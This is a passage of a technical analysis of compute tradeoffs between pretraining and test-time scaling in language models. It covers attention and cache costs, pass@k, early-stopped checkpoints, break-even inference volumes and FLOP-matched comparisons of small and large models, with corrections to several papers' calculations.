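Sadhukhan and colleagues say that attention takes 10 to 1,000 times the resources that the weights do once answers exceed 4,096 tokens. For a dense model as large as OLMo-2-32B, even a factor of 10 is too high near that length. With I at 300, the formula gives 2.6 at 4,096 tokens and reaches 10 only at about 16,000. Small models and mixture-of-experts models have higher ratios because they use fewer parameters per token.

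Small models are affected most because their caches are large for their size. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has more than fifty times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes for the same text. Across the Qwen3 models, doubling the number of parameters increases the cache by a factor of 1.18. The factor is 1.27 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1.55 for its older OPT models.

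The main experiments used Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest. The researchers varied either the maximum length of the chain of thought or the number of samples. They looked for the most accurate model at each level of resource use, which they calculated from the specifications of Nvidia's B200 chip. For repeated sampling they measured pass@k, so those results don't account for the difficulty of choosing the right answer from the samples.

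By FLOPs alone, each model size was the best choice over some range of budgets. With memory included, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones even at accuracies below 40%, and the smallest model was the best choice only where accuracy was negligible. Below 14 billion parameters, moving to a larger model was a better use of extra compute than generating longer chains or more samples. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models benefited from chains of more than 10,000 tokens. Choosing models by the measure that includes memory reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The researchers conclude that earlier studies, which counted only FLOPs, had overrated small models that generate many tokens.

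They illustrate the change by comparing a 14-billion-parameter model that generates 8,000 tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model given the same compute. If they count only the arithmetic of the weights, the smaller model can generate 24,000 tokens, which is enough for most of the tasks. If attention dominates the compute, it can generate only about 9,000.

The threshold varies between model families. It was 7 billion parameters, rather than 14 billion, in a second family of Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model in that family has an unusually small cache, and the 14-billion one has twice the parameters but 3.4 times the cache. Comparisons should therefore account for the specific models' designs as well as their parameter counts.

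The ranking of model sizes also depends on whether the models use full attention. Sadhukhan and colleagues tested sparse attention, in which each new token reads only a limited number of the stored keys and values. This replaces the w² terms with terms proportional to w, and small models were again the best choice over a wider range of budgets. An idealised version that always finds the most relevant tokens raised accuracy by up to 60 percentage points at low budgets. A practical version that selects whole blocks of tokens gained 45 points and matched full attention's accuracy with less than an eighth of the budget.

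These estimates come from a formula rather than from timing a complete service. The formula adds arithmetic and memory reading as if the hardware did one after the other, though chips can do both at once. Sadhukhan and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only the slower of the two and found nearly the same pattern. The assumption of many simultaneous users matters more, because on a personal computer with one user, reading the weights can take most of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a smaller model may be the better choice in that case.

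Measurements from training support the claim that long chains take more compute than 2nw. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the system deletes the context except for the question and a short carry-over, so the cache can't keep growing. They estimate that reinforcement learning with an average of about 95,000 reasoning tokens would take 7 months on one H100 with this method and 27 months with ordinary chains. 2nw would be the same for both, because they generate the same number of tokens.

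The w² terms matter even when someone trades training against generation within a single model. If a less-trained checkpoint needs three times as many tokens and generates them in one chain, its attention compute rises ninefold. If it generates them as three separate samples of the original length, all of its inference compute only triples. The 2nw estimate is the same in both cases.

### Two consequences of the constants

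Training a model on t tokens takes as much compute as generating 3t tokens, since 6nt / 2n = 3t. OLMo-2-32B was trained on 6.6 trillion tokens, so its training run took as much compute as generating about 20 trillion. A service that generates 100 billion tokens a day would take about 200 days to match that. Prompt tokens also count towards the total, since they take 2n FLOPs each too.

The identity holds while attention is a small part of the compute for both training and generation. In answers of 98,000 tokens, OLMo-2-32B would use twice 2n FLOPs per token on average, so the training run would equal only about 10 trillion generated tokens. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme case in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, where a model is briefly trained on a long document before it answers questions about it. They calculate that one full training step on a 100,000-token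 document takes as much compute as generating about 120,000 tokens afterwards, or 1.2 generated tokens per training token instead of 3. The ratio is lower because every generated token attends to the entire document, while a token early in the training text attends only to the few tokens before it. If attention used all the compute, the ratio would be 1.

The other consequence is a way to estimate inference compute for a model of unknown size. At 20 training tokens per parameter, t = 20n, so training compute C is 6n × 20n = 120n². Solving for n gives n = √(C/120), and a forward pass for one token takes

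2n = 2√(C/120) ≈ 0.18√C

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs would thus need about 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. A model trained with a hundred times as much compute would need only ten times as many FLOPs per token, because the number of training tokens would also grow tenfold.

Most developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so the rule overestimates inference compute for their models. For OLMo-2-32B, which used about 206 tokens per parameter and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of training compute, the rule gives 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, more than three times the actual 6.4 × 10¹⁰. For other ratios of tokens to parameters, the coefficient is 2/√(6 × ratio), which is 0.057 for OLMo-2-32B. For a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio should use active parameters.

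## Replacing longer training of one model with more generated tokens

The cleanest way to test whether generated tokens can replace training is to compare checkpoints of one model, which share the same size, design and tokenizer and differ only in how much training they have had. Researchers pick a target accuracy and measure how many tokens each checkpoint must generate to reach it. Every checkpoint uses the same 2n FLOPs per generated token, so the ratio of their token counts equals the ratio of their inference compute, as long as the texts are short.

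Using a checkpoint from the middle of a training run slightly understates what a shorter run could achieve. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the setting for how much each step adjusts the weights) towards the end of a run, which improves the model. The checkpoint has missed most of that phase. A developer who planned to stop there would lower the rate sooner and get a better model for the same 6nt FLOPs.

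### Correcting planted errors with OLMo-2-32B

Essential AI ran a test of this kind in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, using problems that came with flawed solutions. The researchers started from GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up set of 1,209 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, turned each correct solution into a short program, inserted an error and turned the result back into text. One of the seven kinds of error was a wrong starting value. The other six were a changed calculation, an extra step or a missing step, either in the middle of the solution or at its end. The researchers discarded 240 cases in which the final answer hadn't changed, which left 8,223 flawed solutions.

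The prompt contains the problem, the flawed solution and the word "Wait,", and a checkpoint continues the text. In one example, a man buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The flawed solution calculates $80 for the radiator and $150 for the mechanic but gives the total as $80. After "Wait,", an early checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model generated text saying it had forgotten the mechanic and corrected the total to $230.

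To measure the trade between training and test-time compute, the researchers used the OLMo-2-32B checkpoints and lengthened their answers by inserting "Wait," twice. This let weaker checkpoints answer as many questions correctly as stronger ones. The researchers drew an iso-accuracy curve for each of several target numbers of correct answers, counting training compute as 6nt and test-time compute as 2nw. The required test-time compute fell as training compute rose.

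A separate experiment suggests why. It compared three conditions: no prompt, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". When a checkpoint responded to "Wait," by explicitly acknowledging an error, it was about as accurate as with "Wait, I made a mistake". When it didn't acknowledge one, it was no more accurate than with no prompt. Later checkpoints acknowledged errors more often, so they probably needed less text to recover.

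The experiment supports the idea that generating more tokens can replace longer training, but it doesn't establish how many tokens replace a given amount of training. It covers one model and one altered benchmark, and the results appear only as a plot, without the underlying numbers. The researchers left out one of the eleven checkpoints, at 1,192 billion tokens, because it was an outlier that distorted the plot. They also didn't add training and inference compute together to see which checkpoint would use the least in total.

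Planted errors also make "Wait," unusually useful, since there is always a mistake to find. The same checkpoints were much worse at correcting their own mistakes. This test used only problems that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong, and showed each checkpoint its own wrong solution. Only 26 of 40 checkpoints corrected any of their own errors on GSM8K-Platinum, whereas all 40 corrected some planted errors. Selecting problems this way made them harder, so the comparison isn't exact.

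Results on ordinary problems are mixed too. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique in *s1*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions and added "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning. Its accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems, and levelled off at about six uses. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) tried the method on four other models. The first "Wait" left the answer unchanged in 70–99% of cases, and adding it twice raised accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points. Some answers switched between right and wrong. A less-trained checkpoint is therefore not guaranteed to reach a target just by reasoning for longer.

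### How pass@k is calculated

Researchers usually score repeated sampling with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is right. The simplest way to measure it is to draw k samples per question, but the result varies a lot from one draw to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number of samples, s, and counted the correct ones, c. For each question they calculated

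pass@k = 1 − C(s − c, k) / C(s, k)

and then averaged over the questions. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer.

If one of ten samples is correct, a random group of eight includes it 80% of the time, so the formula gives a pass@8 of 80%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 57%. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, and the error is largest when s is small. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per question.

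Pass@k has to be computed for each question before averaging, because questions differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their model solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. With eight samples, the chances of at least one success are about 100%, 77% and 4%, which average 60%. Averaging the three probabilities first would give 36% per sample and a pass@8 of 97%.

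Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. One of their models solved 37.7% of problems with a single sample and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose among 100 samples. When they instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. A user who wants a program completed often has no tests to run, and would get a result closer to 44.5%.

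### Stopping TinyLlama's training early

In *FLOP-Efficient Training*, Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026) asked how early a developer could stop training if the model were allowed several samples per question. Their main example is TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on about 2 trillion tokens. They tested its checkpoints on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of 164 programming problems.

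With eight samples per problem, one early checkpoint matched the finished model's single-sample score after 7.6% of the finished model's training compute, a saving of 92.44%. Amer and colleagues reduce the saving to 85.5% to account for the test-time runs needed during training. That deduction is hard to reproduce with 2nw. Eight samples of 512 tokens for each of the 164 problems take about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, roughly a ten-millionth of TinyLlama's training compute, so even thousands of such runs would barely change the saving.

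They also propose a rule for deciding when to stop:

1. Fit a curve to the accuracy of the checkpoints so far, and use it to predict the accuracy at the end of training.
2. Test the current checkpoint with one, two and four samples, and fit a second curve to predict its accuracy with more.
3. Find the smallest number of samples that would match the predicted final accuracy while using less compute in total.
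4. Stop once such a number exists and ten further checks have brought no improvement.

On TinyLlama, this rule saved 90.7% of training compute and gave a pass@8 score 0.6 percentage points above the finished model's single-answer score. But the "compute in total" in the third step includes only the inference used for testing, which is tiny, so the rule would stop training at the same point however many questions the model was going to answer.

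The size of the saving also depends on small differences between checkpoints. The checkpoint behind the 92.44% figure beat the finished model by 0.45 points, less than the 0.6 points that one HumanEval problem is worth. Another checkpoint, with a saving of 93.28%, fell 1.42 points short of the finished model even with eight samples. A third, with almost four times as much training as the first, beat the finished model by only 0.19 points. The best of many checkpoints can score well partly by luck, so a developer should confirm the match on questions that weren't used to choose it.

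### Comparing checkpoints at the same k

Comparing eight samples from the early checkpoint with a single answer from the finished model mixes the effects of training and sampling. The comparison is fair if the developer would deploy the finished model with single answers and has a reliable verifier for the early one, but a developer with such a verifier could use it on the finished model too. Finished TinyLlama scores 3.03 points higher with eight samples than with a single answer, which puts it about 2.6 points ahead of the early checkpoint with eight samples.

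Amer and colleagues' results for Pythia, an older family of open models, allow the same comparison at several model sizes. The early checkpoints were trained on 168 billion tokens over 80,000 steps and the final ones on 300 billion over 143,000 steps, so stopping early saves 44% of training compute. (The paper's table lists these token counts in trillions.) The scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Training steps | One answer | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
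|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, HumanEval | 80,000 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| | 143,000 | 3.04 | 4.01 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B, HumanEval | 80,000 | 8.5 | 6.47 | 8.84 | 11.49 | 17.07 |
| | 143,000 | 6.7 | 8.38 | 11.02 | 14.01 | 20.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, HumanEval | 80,000 | 6.8 | 8.17 | 11.09 | 13.96 | 20.12 |
| | 143,000 | 6.8 | 10.28 | 13.22 | 16.40 | 24.39 |
| Pythia-2.8B, GSM8K | 80,000 | 1.54 | 6.29 | 11.29 | 18.19 | 35.86 |
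| | 143,000 | 2.04 | 6.30 | 11.30 | 18.73 | 38.21 |

Amer and colleagues highlight that the early 2.8-billion-parameter checkpoint scores 8.84% on HumanEval with eight samples, while the final checkpoint scores 6.7% with a single answer. But the table lists 8.5% for a single answer from the early checkpoint, which is higher than its pass@4 score. That can't happen if both scores use the same sampling settings, so either the 8.5% is a misprint or the single answers were generated with different settings. If the 8.5% is correct, the early checkpoint was already ahead without extra samples.

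At equal k, the final checkpoint scores higher than the early one for all three model sizes, on both tests and at every k from 4 to 64. On HumanEval, the early 6.9-billion-parameter checkpoint needs roughly twice as many samples to match the final one. Its pass@16 of 13.96% is slightly above the final checkpoint's pass@8 of 13.22%. The 1-billion-parameter model needs between two and four times as many to match the same pass@8. The gaps are much smaller on GSM8K, perhaps because weak models sometimes guess the right number.

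Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, also found that training continues to matter with many samples. They tested Pythia checkpoints of several sizes on 128 GSM8K problems and, for each k, fitted

−log(pass@k) = E + A / Cᵅ

where C is pretraining compute and E is the part that more training can't remove. The exponent α rose from about 0.12 for single answers to 0.38 at k = 10,000. Ten times the training compute therefore divides the second term by 1.3 for single answers and by 2.4 for 10,000 samples. E fell to nearly zero by about 100 samples. Sampling removed the plateau in the scores, but it didn't make further training less useful.

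A comparison at equal k should also let each system use a suitable temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for single answers and 0.8 for pass@100, because a large set of samples benefits from variety. Using 0.8 for both would lower the single-answer score.

### Replacing the oracle with a real verifier

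Amer and colleagues also tested methods that have to choose one answer. They took checkpoints of FineMath, a 3-billion-parameter model, during further training on mathematics, and compared majority voting with a search in which a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model scores the solutions. The weighted version of this search adds together the scores of identical answers and chooses the answer with the highest total. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but all the accuracy scores are multiples of 1/93, which suggests that the test used 93 problems instead of the full 500.

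| Samples | 10B tokens: pass@k | 10B: majority | 10B: weighted search | 50B tokens: pass@k | 50B: majority | 50B: weighted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 18.3 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 24.7 | 11.8 | 12.9 | 29.0 | 18.3 | 21.5 |
| 16 | 53.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 59.1 | 36.6 | 37.6 |
| 32 | 67.7 | 26.9 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 38.7 | 39.8 |

With a single answer, the 10-billion-token checkpoint scores 12.9% and the 50-billion-token checkpoint scores 15.1%. Measured by pass@k, the earlier checkpoint needs two samples to catch up. With weighted search, four samples give it no improvement, and of the sample counts tested, only 16 brings it above 15.1%. Its pass@4 score is 24.73%, which the paper's discussion of latency wrongly presents as the result of verifier-based search with four samples.

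Pass@k also hides much of the benefit of the additional training. At 16 samples, the two checkpoints are 5 points apart by pass@k but 18 with weighted search, probably because the earlier checkpoint produces fewer correct samples per problem. One correct sample is enough for pass@k, but a vote or an imperfect verifier can easily fail to select it from among fifteen wrong ones.

### The break-even volume

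The break-even volume is the amount of use at which an early checkpoint's extra inference compute equals the training compute it saved. Let r be the share of the full training compute that the early checkpoint used, and λ its inference compute per question as a multiple of the fully trained model's. Let W be the number of tokens the fully trained model would generate over its lifetime. Stopping early uses no more compute in total if

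r × 6nt + λ × 2nW ≤ 6nt + 2nW

Moving the training terms to one side gives 2nW(λ − 1) ≤ 6nt(1 − r), and dividing by 2n(λ − 1) gives

W ≤ 3(1 − r)t / (λ − 1)

The number of parameters cancels out. The number of training tokens saved is (1 − r)t, and each one offsets the extra compute for 3/(λ − 1) tokens of ordinary use.

Amer and colleagues print the same formula with a 6 in place of the 3. They derive it in their appendix by assuming that a training token takes six times as much compute as an inference token, and they cite Kaplan and colleagues for this. But Kaplan and colleagues estimate 6n FLOPs per training token and 2n per inference token, so the ratio is 3. The 6 is the number of FLOPs per parameter for each training token, and it would be the ratio only if inference took one FLOP per parameter.

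The mistake doubles every volume in their table of examples. For r = 0.4, λ = 8 and 3 trillion training tokens, they give 1.54 trillion inference tokens. The correct figure is 3 × 0.6 × 3 trillion / 7, or 0.77 trillion, which is about 750 million answers of 1,024 tokens. Their main text also describes the volume as including the extra samples, but in the derivation it is the fully trained model's volume, and the early checkpoint would generate λ times as many tokens.

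Their most favourable example falls from 70 billion answers to 35 billion. It also assumes λ is only 1.2. Eight samples give a λ of about 8 if the prompt is short. λ can be lower if all samples share the processing of one prompt, but the prompt would have to be 34 times as long as an answer for eight samples to give 1.2.

The corrected formula gives much smaller volumes for the systems that Amer and colleagues tested:

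- **TinyLlama.** With 92.44% of training saved, eight samples and 2 trillion training tokens, the break-even volume is 0.79 trillion tokens. A service that would otherwise generate 100 billion tokens a day would reach it in eight days. This leaves out the verifier, which is reasonable for programs with existing tests.
- **Pythia-6.9B.** If both checkpoints use repeated sampling and the early one needs twice as many samples, λ is 2. Saving 44% of 300 billion training tokens then pays for about 400 billion tokens from the final checkpoint, counting all of its samples.
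- **FineMath.** Stopping at 10 billion tokens saves 40 billion. Sixteen samples, each read by a verifier half the model's size, make λ about 24. The break-even volume is only about 5 billion tokens, or 10 million answers of 500 tokens.

Early stopping therefore saves the most compute for models that get little use before they are replaced, such as research prototypes or models that a developer retrains often. With heavier use, the extra samples eventually take more compute than the skipped training would have. Roberts and colleagues, who also let model size vary, found that models intended for repeated sampling should be trained on more tokens per parameter.

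The estimates also assume that λ stays the same after post-training, which may not be true. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model that had processed between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. With equal reinforcement learning compute, the longer-trained checkpoints scored higher, and they improved faster as that compute increased. If a developer plans to use reinforcement learning, a λ measured on the raw checkpoints could therefore be too low, and the true break-even volume could be smaller than estimated.

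## Comparing a small model that thinks longer with a larger model at equal FLOPs

Training a smaller model also saves compute, because fewer parameters mean fewer FLOPs for each training token and for each token the model later generates. The developer can use the saved compute for longer answers or more samples. In the best-known experiments, small models with extra test-time compute beat much larger ones on easy and medium questions, but the larger model answered each question only once. The advantage shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when the FLOP count includes the verifier, when the larger model also gets extra test-time compute, or when the small model needs many more tokens per answer.

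*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, August 2024) set out the usual method for this comparison, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The small model in the paper had no training in long reasoning, so its extra tokens came from revising answers and sampling many of them.

### The FLOP-matched rule

Suppose a small model has n parameters and a larger one has M times as many. Both train on t tokens. Over its lifetime, the larger model would generate W tokens by answering each question once, so it uses M(6nt + 2nW) FLOPs in total. The small model uses the same total if it multiplies its inference compute by an allowance that satisfies

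6nt + allowance × 2nW = M(6nt + 2nW)

Let R be W/t, the number of lifetime inference tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. Dividing both sides by 2nW and rearranging gives

allowance = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The first term exists because the small model uses fewer FLOPs per token. It can generate M tokens with the FLOPs the larger model uses for one, regardless of how many tokens are generated in total.

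The second term comes from the saved training compute, a fixed amount shared across all the answers. With M = 14, the small model saves 13 × 6nt FLOPs in training, enough for it to generate 39t extra tokens. At R = 0.16, the ordinary load is only 0.16t tokens, so the savings cover 244 extra tokens for each ordinary one, and the allowance is 258. At R = 0.79, the allowance is 63. At R = 22, the savings cover fewer than two extra tokens for each ordinary one, and the allowance is 16.

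Snell and colleagues used these three values of R. The allowances are close to the budgets of 256, 64 and 16 samples that they had already tested. For a model trained on 6.6 trillion tokens, like OLMo-2-32B, a service that generates 100 billion tokens a day would reach R = 0.16 in 11 days, R = 0.79 in 52 days and R = 22 in four years.

### Results by difficulty

Snell and colleagues used PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, as the small model and tested it on MATH-500. They sampled 2,048 answers to each question from this model and sorted the questions into five equal-sized bins by the share of answers that were correct. Difficulty is therefore relative to that model, and the fifth bin holds the questions it almost never solves.

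The small model could use extra compute in two ways. The first was revision. After fine-tuning on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, the model wrote a chain of attempts, each with the four most recent ones in its context. It turned about 38% of its right answers back into wrong ones, so a verifier or a majority vote chose the final answer from the whole chain. The second was search, in which a process reward model either picked among complete solutions or guided the search step by step.

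The best method depended on the question's difficulty. Easy questions benefited most from a single chain of revisions, and harder ones from a mix of revisions and independent attempts. Step-by-step search helped on the third and fourth difficulty bins. On the easiest questions, it did worse as the budget grew because it found solutions that exploited the verifier's mistakes, such as ones padded with repetitive steps. By choosing the method separately for each bin, Snell and colleagues could beat best-of-N sampling (taking the answer the verifier scores highest among N) with as little as a quarter of the samples.

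They then compared this system with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. At low R, extra test-time compute usually won on the first three bins and sometimes on the fourth. At high R, it kept its advantage only on easy questions. On the hardest bin, no test-time method made much progress, and the larger model was the better use of the compute. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, includes the main condition when it reports that the small model wins "on problems it can partly solve".

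### Conditions that favoured the small model

The larger model got no extra test-time compute. That was a natural baseline in 2024, but every frontier model now reasons before answering, according to *Exstill*, and providers let customers choose how much. If the larger model draws j samples per question, the small one can draw M + 3(M − 1)/(jR) samples for each sample from the larger model at equal FLOPs. Extra samples from the larger model therefore have the same effect on the comparison as a heavier inference load.

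Snell and colleagues measured test-time compute by the number of answers sampled and did not count the verifier's compute. Running a verifier the size of the small model once on each answer would take about as much compute as generating the answers, so the same FLOP budget would allow about half as many samples.

For simplicity, they also left out the compute for estimating difficulty. The estimate took 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest allowance, so a real system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute. Their comparison with the larger model used difficulty bins based on the known answers. In separate tests, bins based on the verifier's scores worked almost as well, but these also took 2,048 samples per question.

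The last condition is that the larger model had more parameters but no more training data. If the small model had 20 training tokens per parameter, the larger one would have only 1.4, far below the ratio that gives the lowest loss. A developer with 14 times the training compute would do better to increase parameters and data by about 3.7 times each. The resulting model would be stronger for the same training compute and would also use fewer FLOPs per generated token. For a larger model with a times the parameters and b times the training tokens, the rule becomes

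allowance = a + 3(ab − 1)/R

With a = 1, this is the checkpoint comparison of the previous section. Holding the training data fixed would matter less if the small model had been heavily overtrained. For example, if it had been trained on 280 tokens per parameter, a model 14 times larger trained on the same data would have 20 tokens per parameter.

The table shows how many samples the small model can afford for each sample from the larger one, changing one condition at a time.

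| R | Snell and colleagues' rule | Verifier as large as the small model | Larger model also draws 8 samples | Parameters and data each grow 3.7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 129 | 44 | 247 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 32 | 20 | 53 |
| 22 | 16 | 8 | 14 | 5.5 |

At low R, the result depends most on whether the larger model also draws extra samples, while at high R it depends most on how the larger model was scaled.

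### Equal inference compute without the training savings

In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared models at equal inference FLOPs and ignored training compute. This is a harder test for the small model because the compute saved in training isn't added to its inference budget, so it can generate only M times as many tokens as the larger model.

In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues used two sizes of Llemma, a family of models specialised in mathematics, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, so M is about 4.9. They report that the smaller model needed about half as many FLOPs as the larger one to reach similar accuracy. The table gives results from their appendix for 32 samples from the 7B model and 8 from the 34B model. Weighted votes count each solution in proportion to its reward-model score. REBASE, a search method they introduced, generates more continuations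 of the partial solutions that the reward model scores highly.

| Problems and method | Accuracy, 7B / 34B (%) | Listed FLOPs, 7B / 34B (10¹²) | FLOPs with reward model, 7B / 34B (10¹²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, majority vote | 41.0 / 39.9 | 125 / 152 | not needed |
| MATH, weighted vote | 43.5 / 41.0 | 125 / 152 | 734 / 305 |
| MATH, REBASE and weighted vote | 46.8 / 42.9 | 148 / 177 | 867 / 354 |
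| GSM8K, majority vote | 80.0 / 84.3 | 74 / 90 | not needed |
| GSM8K, weighted vote | 85.4 / 86.0 | 74 / 90 | 433 / 179 |
| GSM8K, REBASE and weighted vote | 87.3 / 86.9 | 83 / 99 | 484 / 197 |

The last column is a recalculation that includes the reward model's FLOPs, which Wu and colleagues appear to have left out. They list the same FLOPs for majority voting, which needs no reward model, as for weighted voting, which needs one. The reward model has 34 billion parameters, so reading a solution with it takes almost five times as many FLOPs as writing the solution with the 7B model. With the reward model included, the small model's system uses about 2.4 times as much compute as the larger model's, instead of about 17% less.

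Only the majority-vote results are a fair comparison at the listed FLOPs. In those results, the 7B model is 1.1 percentage points ahead on MATH and 4.3 behind on GSM8K. This supports the claim that the two sizes perform similarly at this budget, which is much weaker than the headline claim.

Wu and colleagues also explain why small models do worse than larger ones at large budgets. With more samples, the accuracy of a majority vote levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right. If the most common answer is more frequent than the next by a margin δ, the bound on the chance that a vote over k samples picks a different answer falls roughly as e^(−kδ²/2). A small margin therefore requires many samples. With δ = 0.1, every 200 additional samples reduce the bound only by a factor of e, about 2.7. On MATH, the 7B model was better up to about 128 samples,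 after which the 34B model was better.

In a further test on GSM8K with Pythia models, they fitted a formula for the best model size at each inference budget C:

log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ n + 2.03

The formula implies that with ten times the inference compute, a developer should use a model about 6.9 times larger and generate only about 1.4 times as many tokens. Small models with many samples are best at small budgets, but most of any increase in compute should go into model size. This fit doesn't appear to count the reward model either, and it covers only one model family on one easy benchmark.

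### A 3-billion-parameter model against one with 405 billion

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested a much greater difference in model size. They used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with verifiers of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and chose the sampling or search method to suit the model, the verifier and the problem's difficulty.

With a budget of 512 samples, the 1-billion-parameter Llama solved 72.2% of MATH-500, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama solved 71.4% with single answers, a difference of four problems out of 500. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the small model scored 10.0% and the large one 23.3%. The 3-billion-parameter Llama beat the 405-billion-parameter model on both tests, with 75.6% on MATH-500 and 30.0% on AIME, though its lead on AIME was only two problems.

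Liu and colleagues conclude that small models can cut total FLOPs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They list the first four rows below, and the fifth is a correction.

| System | Training FLOPs | Inference FLOPs on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B with extra test-time compute | 1.62 × 10²³ | 3.07 × 10¹⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-405B, single answers | 3.65 × 10²⁵ | 4.25 × 10¹⁷ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B with extra test-time compute | 7.56 × 10²³ | 8.15 × 10¹⁷ |
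| DeepSeek-R1, single answers | 5.96 × 10²⁵ | 4.03 × 10¹⁸ |
| DeepSeek-R1, counting active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The totals are almost entirely training compute because the inference column covers only a few hundred questions. R is close to zero, which is the most favourable case for a small model. Even so, the two savings in the table are factors of 225 and 79.

The inference count again seems to leave out the verifier. Dividing the 3B model's inference FLOPs by 2n gives 51 million tokens, or about 100,000 per MATH-500 question. If a 7-billion-parameter verifier read all of them, the system would use 2.4 times as much inference compute as the 405B model instead of 28% less. With a 72-billion-parameter verifier, it would use 18 times as much. The saved training compute would still cover the extra inference compute for about 30 billion questions with the smaller verifier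 and 2.5 billion with the larger one, not counting the compute needed to train the verifier.

In the DeepSeek comparison, the listed figures match R1's total of 671 billion parameters, but R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With active parameters, R1's training compute is only about four times that of the 7B model, and the small model's system uses almost four times *more* inference compute than R1. The 7B model also learned from 800,000 reasoning samples that R1 had generated, so R1 had to be trained first. The 7B model beat R1 on AIME, by 83.3% to 79.8%, but R1 led on MATH-500, by 97.3% to 95.2%.

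Liu and colleagues' results for the Qwen2.5 family are better evidence, because every model size got extra test-time compute. With single answers on MATH-500, the models with 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters scored 31.6%, 76.8% and 83.8%. With the best test-time method for each, they scored 76.4%, 91.0% and 91.8%. The 7B model's 91.0% depended on a 72B verifier, but with a 7B verifier it still scored 88.0%, above the 72B model's single answers, so extra test-time compute can replace a tenfold difference in size on this benchmark.

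Test-time compute replaced less training compute on harder problems. The same 7B model scored 36.7% on AIME with the 72B verifier, while the 7B model trained on R1's reasoning scored 63.3% with single answers.

Anyone repeating these comparisons should count tokens instead of samples. Liu and colleagues found that with the same model and sampling budget, one verifier favoured longer steps and so led to nearly twice as many generated tokens as another.

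### When the small model writes longer answers

The FLOP-matched rule assumes that both models write equally long answers, but reasoning models often differ in answer length. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured both accuracy and output length on 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science. A 2026 revision includes four Qwen3.5 models. Three are mixture-of-experts models, so the FLOPs below use active parameters.

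| Model | Active parameters | Accuracy | Tokens per question | 2nw per question (FLOPs) | Price of all 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 21.5% | 116,222 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | $3.50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 46.0% | 43,364 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | $8.70 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 53.5% | 23,554 | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | $9.80 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 67.5% | 26,178 | 8.9 × 10¹⁴ | $12.30 |

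The largest model was three times as accurate as the 9B model and used less than half the compute per answer, because it generated fewer tokens. It was also more accurate and used fewer FLOPs on each of the three subjects.

The largest model has only 1.9 times as many active parameters as the 9B model. If both trained on the same number of tokens, the allowance at R = 22 is about 2.0. The 9B model writes 4.4 times as many tokens per question as the largest model, so a single answer exceeds the allowance. One answer would fit only if R were below about 1.

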